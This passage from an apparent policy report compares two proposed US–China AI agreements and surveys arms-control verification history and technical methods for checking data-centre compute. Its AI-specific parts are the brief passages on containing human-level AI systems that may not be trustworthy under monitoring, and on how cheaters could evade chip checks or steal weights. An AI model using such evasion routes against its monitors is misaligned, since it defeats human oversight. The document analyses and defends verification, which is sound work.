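If the treaty had only a FLOP limit, anyone with 1,000 hidden chips could break it within a month, and inspectors would have to find the training run in that time. If it also had a chip limit, a group that stayed within its 16 chips would need five years to train a forbidden model. A group that gathered more chips would break the treaty before training anything, so inspectors could act as soon as they found the chips. A chip limit without a FLOP limit would not restrict what a government trained inside its monitored data centres.

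The pairing protects the upper limit much better than the lower one. The owner of a legal 16-chip cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without approval and reach about 2 × 10^23 within a year. Nobody would inspect the site, so the authorities would depend on informants or intelligence to find out. Chips can run faster with a less precise number format. If that doubled their speed, every time in the table would halve. Owners might also link several small clusters, which is a problem for those who search for undeclared sites.

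The last row shows how quickly a state could break out openly. A government with 100,000 H100s in monitored halls could expel the inspectors, exceed the Strict Threshold the same day, and reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI, and they rely on other states to respond quickly to a breakout.

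### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, for three reasons, although Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea. First, better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a fixed FLOP limit would allow steadily more capable AI. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold by itself, with little warning. Third, researchers might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips. If any of this went far enough, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable even if possible.

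The restrictions would cover research that leads towards superintelligence or helps people evade the checks. Research on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would continue. States would verify compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

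This is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. A training run needs a building full of chips and a large supply of electricity, while a new algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics. Inspectors can recognise a new method if someone brings it to a monitored site, but they are much less likely to discover one that its inventor is holding back. A government that secretly employed a few dozen researchers could keep their work away from monitored sites until it was ready to break out of the agreement.

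Two further objections to controls on research came up in the comments below the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. One commenter wanted penalties for researchers who pass on new discoveries, and proposed a permanent Chinese presence in American laboratories and vice versa. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that if both governments learned of a very efficient method, each could secretly use it, and the deal might not survive. The first commenter answered that the main benefit of the restrictions was delay, and that it was still better for only two governments to know the method than for everyone to know it. The MIRI draft tries to prevent such discoveries altogether. But inspectors who found forbidden research would have to report it to someone, and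 a report to the council would reach both governments, since both sit on it.

### Enforcement, costs and staged adoption

The draft's export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are aimed mainly at countries that stay outside the agreement. If a state or group works towards superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They may then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording could cover sabotage or a military strike, and a government would want to know which before joining.

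Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose sensitive information, and that governments could misuse the power to monitor computing and keep track of researchers. On the risk of misuse, they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That is a good argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who expect AI to remain an ordinary, if powerful, technology would be accepting real surveillance to prevent something they think unlikely.

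Scher and colleagues set no fixed end date for the restrictions. They suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the AI. They accept that the political will for all this does not exist. Their staged plan starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds the more burdensome restrictions as support grows. They acknowledge that waiting has a downside, since chips spread and secret facilities become more likely every year.

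### Plan A: development under joint supervision

Plan A is also a deal between Washington and Beijing to delay superintelligence, but by managing progress. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government follows the project's recommendations, so the good outcome is not evidence that the plan would work.

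Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate almost all existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. They then agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models and selling access to them. In the mid-2030s, when the best systems match the most gifted humans, the two governments stop raising the ceiling. Developers use those systems to work on alignment before anyone attempts superintelligence.

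The plan separates two kinds of data centre. An inference data centre may run only models on an approved list. Customers can send in any request, but only the model's verified output may leave, which protects the weights. Companies train models and run experiments in research and development data centres. Several companies would share a guarded campus, where auditors and monitoring devices from both governments would make sure that each company logged its activities. An AI system that does AI research would have to run on a research campus, under tighter controls than an ordinary chatbot. This separation makes verification fairly simple at most sites, because any training at an inference data centre is a violation. The difficult judgements about which experiments are permitted arise only on the research campuses.

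The plan limits the data leaving a research campus to about one megabyte a second, so that stealing a model's weights would be slow. Alexander's estimate that theft over the network would take decades holds only for very large models. Today's biggest models have up to trillions of weights, and copying out a model with one trillion, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days at that speed. Unless models grow several hundredfold, the monitors would have to recognise stolen weights among the permitted data.

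Under Plan A, the governments would also hold back new algorithms and let companies build more capable models mainly by using more chips. Chips are easier to count than ideas, and a thief can't copy them. Most versions of the plan that the project considers would make some research findings public, and its preferred version would do so for almost all of them. A company would then gain little by racing to find a dangerous new method, since its competitors would see it at once.

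The slowdown would still feel fast to most people. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Criticisms of Plan A

The most detailed critique of Plan A, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, also targets the plan's reliance on chips. It accepts that the world will need to slow down at some point but raises concerns about what happens if the deal collapses. The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. By the AI Futures Project's own figures, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes such an explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times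 faster (5 × 5) than in 2030. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster than in 2030, and a process that might have taken a year would take less than a day.

Plan A's answer is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would place nearly all of its data centres where China can destroy them, for example in Mongolia, and China would place its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending an encrypted message allowing them to run. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi names Tom Davidson as the critic worried about dry tinder and cites this threat as part of the project's reply.

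Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Suppose China discovers that the United States has cheated. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own in return, along with much of its economy, all of which it could keep by joining the race instead. China would choose destruction only if it remained convinced that an uncontrolled race was worse than economic ruin, and it might have only days to decide. In the earlier terms for deterrence, the loss L is enormous if the victim retaliates, but the cheater may not believe that the victim will. Forethought suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy both countries' data centres before anyone checked it.

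Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Its author admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small, efficient ones that don't. But governments could add chips later if needed, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

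The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The president and Xi threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic argues that agreements exist to replace such bargaining with rules, and that neither government will expose its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would resolve disputes. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, that they would welcome a better design, and that even an unstructured deal with this much openness would be better than the present situation.

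The MIRI draft does name a decision-making body, but a council of two can deadlock just as easily. Deadlock under a halt leaves large training runs illegal until both members agree to change the rule, while deadlock under Plan A may be over a method that a company is already using.

The same critic thinks the plan gives governments access to almost everything people do with AI. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could come with a guarantee that nobody stores the user's data, against 100 billion without one, or about one in a million. Plan A's author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that every alternative except a halt was worse for privacy. If the first claim is right, negotiators could raise the limit. The critic's other objection is harder to answer. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to keep both governments in the deal, but nothing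 comparable makes them keep the promise about privacy.

Other critics object on political grounds. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president cannot simply reorganise privately owned data centres, because Congress and the courts have their own powers. The policy researcher Séb Krier described the plan as rule by a small elite that decides which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the deal creates a global central planner and says it would substantially reduce AI laboratories' profits. Even without a single planner, officials from two governments would still decide how capable everyone's AI could be.

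### Where the two designs disagree

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New training | None above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | Continues at monitored research sites, below a shared ceiling on capabilities |
| Use of AI | Existing models and safe, specialised new ones | All approved models, including more capable new ones |
| Research | No work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens the checks | Continues, but governments can forbid developers to use a dangerous method |
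| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of data centres |
| End point | When experts agree that alignment methods work | Superintelligence in 2040, in the scenario |
| Main assumption | States can sustain a ban, possibly for decades | People can safely contain AI as capable as the most gifted humans |

The main disagreement is about whether AI can help make AI safe. Plan A depends on developers using human-level systems to solve alignment, even if the systems are not fully trustworthy, while keeping them in guarded data centres and monitoring everything they do. Scher and colleagues call reliance on this approach an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. They also doubt that developers could be justifiably confident that such systems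 were aligned or under control. Existing experiments cannot settle the disagreement because nobody has built these systems yet.

They also disagree about how long a deal can last. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against a very long delay, without naming the MIRI draft. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and ended in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did far worse. The longer a pause continues, the more time a cheater with hidden chips has to catch up, and better technology eventually lets small groups train dangerous models. Alexander adds that delay prolongs other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and pandemics. He concludes that an agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two.

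The MIRI draft has a partial answer, since its limits on research are meant to slow the improvements that would make small groups dangerous. But it concedes that the agreement might not last as long as necessary, and that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. *AI 2040* does not rule out a halt, which it includes as Plan S, and one co-author wrote in the AI Futures Project discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

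Inspectors at known data centres would also have less to check under a halt. Plan A acknowledges that governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research through declarations and physical inspections, without digital access to each other's computers. If research continues, both sides need to see enough of every experiment to judge whether it is allowed. This may expose algorithms to a rival, and the methods for checking experiments safely are less mature. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that could distinguish training from inference and confirm that a site runs only approved models for permitted uses. People would still have to judge whether a new training method is dangerous.

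Both groups expect to start with less than their full designs. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match the rules. He reasons that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. His list of early measures includes chip tracking and whistleblower protections, which would also help verify compliance with the MIRI draft. A government could therefore adopt them before deciding between a halt and supervised development.

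## How have rival states checked each other's compliance before?

Both the MIRI draft and Plan A would let foreign inspectors count equipment in a rival's most sensitive buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed this for nuclear missiles, and international agencies have carried out similar inspections for uranium, plutonium and poison gas. Inspectors have usually been good at confirming what a government declared but much worse at finding what it left out.

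### Nuclear material and the Iraqi failure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each facility sends it an itemised list of the material it holds, with the type, quantity, form and location, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes. The agency compares the lists with its own measurements. In simplified form, the material unaccounted for is

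opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount measured should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has a margin of error of 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

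None of this exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The inspectors were checking declared material, and with the access and state reports they had, they were unlikely to find anything else. Iraq had also enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a 1940s method that other countries had abandoned and few people were watching for.

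Reassessing the system took five years, as *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* recounts. The resulting Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states to declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that reveal traces of undeclared work. But states choose whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

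Inspections in North Korea detected a problem, but other governments failed to find a response that stopped the nuclear programme. The IAEA raised the alarm in 1992, when inspectors found that the country's first declaration did not match the evidence. North Korea then refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Zak notes in a study of the strengthened system. It tested a bomb in 2006.

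### Counting missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries inspected each other directly, without an international agency. Their inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched crews destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991, and made short-notice visits to declared sites. The first stage of the banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked much like that of the SS-25, which was still legal, so American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out.

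The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Continuing the inspections past 2001 might not have helped, because they covered only declared sites.

The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons rather than banning them, so inspectors had to find out how many each side had. Under New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its nose. The inspectors then counted the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Each missile also had a unique number. If inspectors found a missile whose number wasn't on the lists the two sides exchanged, they would have evidence of a violation without counting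 the rest.

New START left out warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons, so inspectors could confirm full compliance while thousands of warheads went uncounted. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Each government then had to rely on its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had banned each party from interfering with the other's national technical means, and Scher and colleagues borrowed that wording for the MIRI draft.

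### Chemical weapons and the unused challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also sends inspectors into private industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared weapons and the civilian plants that make chemicals with possible military uses. By 2023, it had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW also helps members use chemistry for peaceful purposes, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that sharing AI applications could likewise give states a reason to join an AI agreement.

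Again, the declarations were incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The following year, attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

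To address this problem, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The other state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member has ever requested one. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, retaliatory inspections of its own sites, and exposure of the intelligence behind its suspicion. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but it did not deter Syria from violating the convention.

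The procedure might also be too slow for AI. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice and can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the perimeter, a total of five days. In that time, 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier could perform 17 times as many operations as the MIRI draft allows for a training run. An AI treaty would need faster access. It could also follow New START by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits, so that requesting one would not be an accusation.

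### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

No agency verifies compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Members are expected to exchange information every year, and a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

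Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001, but the United States rejected the draft. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) explains that the talks failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. He adds that the technology made the politics harder. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

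After the Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret biological weapons programme partly by counting its supplies. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. This is encouraging for those who want to verify AI agreements by counting chips. But the inspectors had exceptional powers, Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and uncovering the programme still took four years.

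### Three inspections or seven?

In 1958, after rushing through many nuclear tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the US defence research organisation CNA, attributes the difficulty of the talks partly to technical uncertainty about checking compliance. The Americans worried that the Soviet Union was testing secretly. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests, and it carried out three within a week.

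Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect nuclear tests in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismologists could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The American government believed that tests below five kilotons could be concealed, as The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963. The government wanted inspectors to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

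The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspection visits to allow each year. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union offered three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and said the West wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 Khrushchev again agreed to two or three, believing that the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its figure to seven.

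Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 42% chance. By the earlier deterrence formula, three inspections would deter a government only if it would gain less from secret testing than about a quarter of what it would lose from exposure. Seven would deter it if the gain was less than about 72% of the loss. Seismologists could improve the detection estimates, but Kennedy still had to judge how much the Soviet Union would gain from a few secret tests and how large a risk of missing them the United States should accept.

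The governments' behaviour supports Daley's view that both numbers were political judgments. In 1962 Britain proposed a plan with fewer inspections than the American one, although both countries had to distinguish tests from the same Soviet earthquakes. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were needed. An earlier American background paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had rejected an inspection quota "based on a purely political decision". Science still mattered, because better seismology weakened the case for frequent inspections, and both supporters and opponents of a ban drew on real uncertainties. For example, a bomb in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal. Opponents assumed that a cheater could do this easily, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

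In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". According to their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and settle the details later, while the Western governments wanted to know how inspections would work before they agreed on a number.

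On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections. They replied that they would accept a ban, without inspection, on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments signed this ban in August. Underground tests stayed legal because a ban on them would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

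The difference of four inspections was not the only obstacle to agreement. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had concluded in 1962 that haggling over numbers was pointless while Moscow refused any inspections, and Khrushchev's withdrawal of his offer suggests that Rusk may have been right. Governments negotiating over AI could make the same kind of bargain by limiting very large training runs, which need conspicuous data centres, and leaving out research that only an inspector inside a laboratory could check.

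### Applying the IAEA's tools to AI

Krawec's study looks for equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, both for AI models and for compute, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". It considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon. Krawec attributes the IAEA's strength to combining three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and other sources, such as news and trade data. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with evidence that the state does not control.

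She discusses three tools in detail and rates a public database highest. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts correct the errors. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because it depends on companies' willingness to report. She rates inventories of all the hardware in a data centre lowest because they would need an international body with the power to demand them.

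These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easiest would detect the least. A database can reveal that a company is building a large data centre, but it probably can't show how the chips inside are being used. The inventory most resembles the lists that nuclear accounting depends on, and it is the only tool that needs an agreement first. Krawec recommends an international research initiative on verification as an easier step than a new treaty body.

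### A joint proposal from Chinese and Western researchers

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) uses lessons from past cooperation to consider what the two countries could verify together, then examines how governments can turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims.

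An aim such as "avoid reckless AI development" gives an inspector nothing to measure. A checkable version might be "no training run at these ten data centres exceeded 10^24 FLOP between January and June", which specifies places, a period and a quantity. But a checkable claim always leaves out part of the original aim. For example, a state could keep this promise while training a larger model at an eleventh site. Negotiators would need another claim to cover that case, and some parts of the aim might remain uncheckable.

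Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, the first relies on people and institutions that examine a developer's work, the second on technical evidence that a rival can test for itself, and the third on the chips and data centres. Inspectors at a missile base, swabs from a nuclear plant and monitors at a factory gate are rough precedents. Methods for use inside data centres are less mature, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies.

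They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper which some of them co-wrote, found that verification research may be suitable for such cooperation. The test ban offers some support for this, since an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing detection methods that negotiators later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley warns that AI is moving too fast for a process that takes two decades.

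### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The comparison with arms control holds best for chips, which are scarce and countable, like missiles and enriched uranium. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because each is a single object that can carry a serial number, while some plutonium gets stuck in a plant's pipes. But as the failure in Iraq showed, inspectors can miss what a state doesn't declare, and even a perfect register of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data hall next door.

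Governments owned their missiles and could order their bases to admit inspectors, but private companies own most AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles, and states' insistence on sovereignty, may stop verification before technical limits do. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules on its companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can open private plants to inspectors. But the American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

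Civilian use also makes verification harder. Most AI chips, like most fermenters, are used for legal work, so finding them proves very little. An undeclared SS-20 missile is itself a violation, but an inspector who finds 10,000 declared chips still has to learn what they are computing, and may see trade secrets or military work in the process.

Software can also be copied, so deleting a forbidden model in front of inspectors proves less than destroying a missile did. The company may have another copy on a drive that fits in a pocket. In this respect a model is more like a bacterium, which can be regrown from a small hidden sample. A verifier therefore has to detect forbidden training before it finishes or control the chips needed to run the model.

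AI rivals may also have different motives from nuclear rivals. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction in a war, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. As Daley points out, a government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has no such reason for restraint.

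## How could inspectors check what a known data centre is doing?

Counting the chips in a declared data centre doesn't show what they were used for, so inspectors need ways to test a developer's statements about its computing without taking away its code, data or model weights.

### Three statements to test

Baker and colleagues divide the job at a known site into three parts. Suppose a company declares that it trained one model in June, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and that its chips otherwise served customers. Inspectors must confirm that this work took place as described. They must also check that it obeyed the rules, since a company might truthfully declare a forbidden model and hope nobody notices. Finally, they must confirm that the declared work accounts for almost everything the chips did, because the company could also have done a secret training run in the same building.

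Success at one of these tasks doesn't make up for failure at another. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of undeclared runs, a government that wants to cheat will choose an undeclared run. By the earlier deterrence formula, a 95% chance of detection deters a government whose gain from cheating is less than 19 times its possible loss, while a 40% chance deters it only if the gain is less than two-thirds of the loss.

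Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence. Each could in principle cover all these tasks alone, so if one failed, inspectors could still rely on the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Most direct view of the computation | A capable state could probably get round today's features |
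| Network taps | Devices record data moving between chips, or into and out of the site | Work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| External sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked, and trusted chips rerun part of the declared work | Work with existing chips | Imprecise, and probably need separate trusted computers |
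| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, networks and communications | May work without the other side's cooperation | More hostile, and third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

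The methods apply to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Most of these methods would not detect someone misusing a finished model on a handful of chips.

### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. The verifier could require software that logs the chip's work and signs the log with a secret key. This would produce a certificate linking a particular model to the code and data that produced it. Manufacturers could also build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation that their owner is complying. This would limit even chips in places the verifier has never found. But whoever sends the confirmations could cripple a rival's AI industry by withholding them, so Baker and colleagues point to designs in which several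 parties must approve withholding them.

The problem with this layer is that the chip doing the work also reports on it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced chips with some of the necessary features, but those features have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own version of the technology and AMD's. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon with an update, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A Chinese verifier would also have to trust the American company that designed the chip, and an American verifier would have the same problem with Huawei.

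Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because their makers can put security ahead of speed. A network tap copies the signals that pass through a cable. A tap at the edge of a data centre copies customers' requests, the model's answers and any files that enter or leave. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these taps would initially cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost.

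Taps at the edge of a data centre are better suited to monitoring inference than training, because during training the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another but little needs to leave the building until the model is finished. Taps between the chips would see those exchanges, but would have to handle much heavier traffic. The equipment that carries this traffic is often proprietary, and manufacturers sometimes seal it into the same package as the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, describes an alternative in which a small "guarantee processor" encrypts and authenticates each AI chip's data. It could count the operations in a training run, and would destroy its own secret keys if anyone broke into it.

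Sensors can measure electricity, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside the computation. These measurements reveal much less about a company's secrets than its network traffic does. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests that verifiers first observe sample workloads at a site to learn which patterns of power use and network activity go with permitted work. Large training runs need very fast connections among many chips, so an agreement could limit the speed of those connections and let inspectors monitor them. Power meters are mainly useful for estimating how much work the chips did in total, and can't show whether a developer used forbidden training data.

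### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Inspectors would need to confirm the company's declared run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The most recent detailed design for this kind of check is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Naci Cankaya of MIRI published it in June 2026 as a working draft and invited corrections. It follows a customer's request through the system, and much the same steps could apply to training if the network taps can handle the traffic.

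The company first commits to a record of its training run by giving the verifier hashes of its training code, its data, and the model's weights at regular intervals during the run. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the model from the hashes, but the company can no longer substitute different files without getting caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the use of saved weights in treaty checks to a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit.

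The taps produce a record that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the company stores the data. The company needs to know that the taps aren't leaking its secrets, so a splitter in the optical fibre gives it a copy of whatever they send. The company then recalculates the hashes and checks that they match. The splitter consists of strands of glass fused together, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope.

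Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks segments of the run at random. For each segment, the company must produce the weights at its start, the data used in it and the settings of the machines. If a file is missing or doesn't match its hash, the company fails the check.

The recomputation takes place in a small, guarded room at the company's own site, connected to outside networks only by a few controlled links. Shavit proposed a neutral set of computers that both sides trust. Cankaya doubts that rivals can build one. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to make electronics that two hostile states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, the company, the verifier and a third party each supply their own computers. All of the computers receive the same inputs and rerun the same segment, and no result leaves the room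 unless their answers match. A simpler device makes the comparison with the answer the company claimed. The fast chips that do the calculation never receive that answer, so a compromised chip can't just repeat it.

If rerunning the segment from its starting weights produces the final weights the company committed to, that part of the declaration passes the check. By default, the verifier learns only which hashes passed. If the rerun produces different weights, the company may have lied about the work or its settings, or something may have broken. If the three sets of computers produce different results from one another, someone has to investigate the computers.

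*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an efficient way for a referee to settle a dispute between two parties who claim different results for the same computation. The referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee then repeats the comparison within the half that contains the error. After about 20 rounds, this narrows a dispute over a million steps to one step, and the referee can rerun only that step. The method works only if at least one party is honest.

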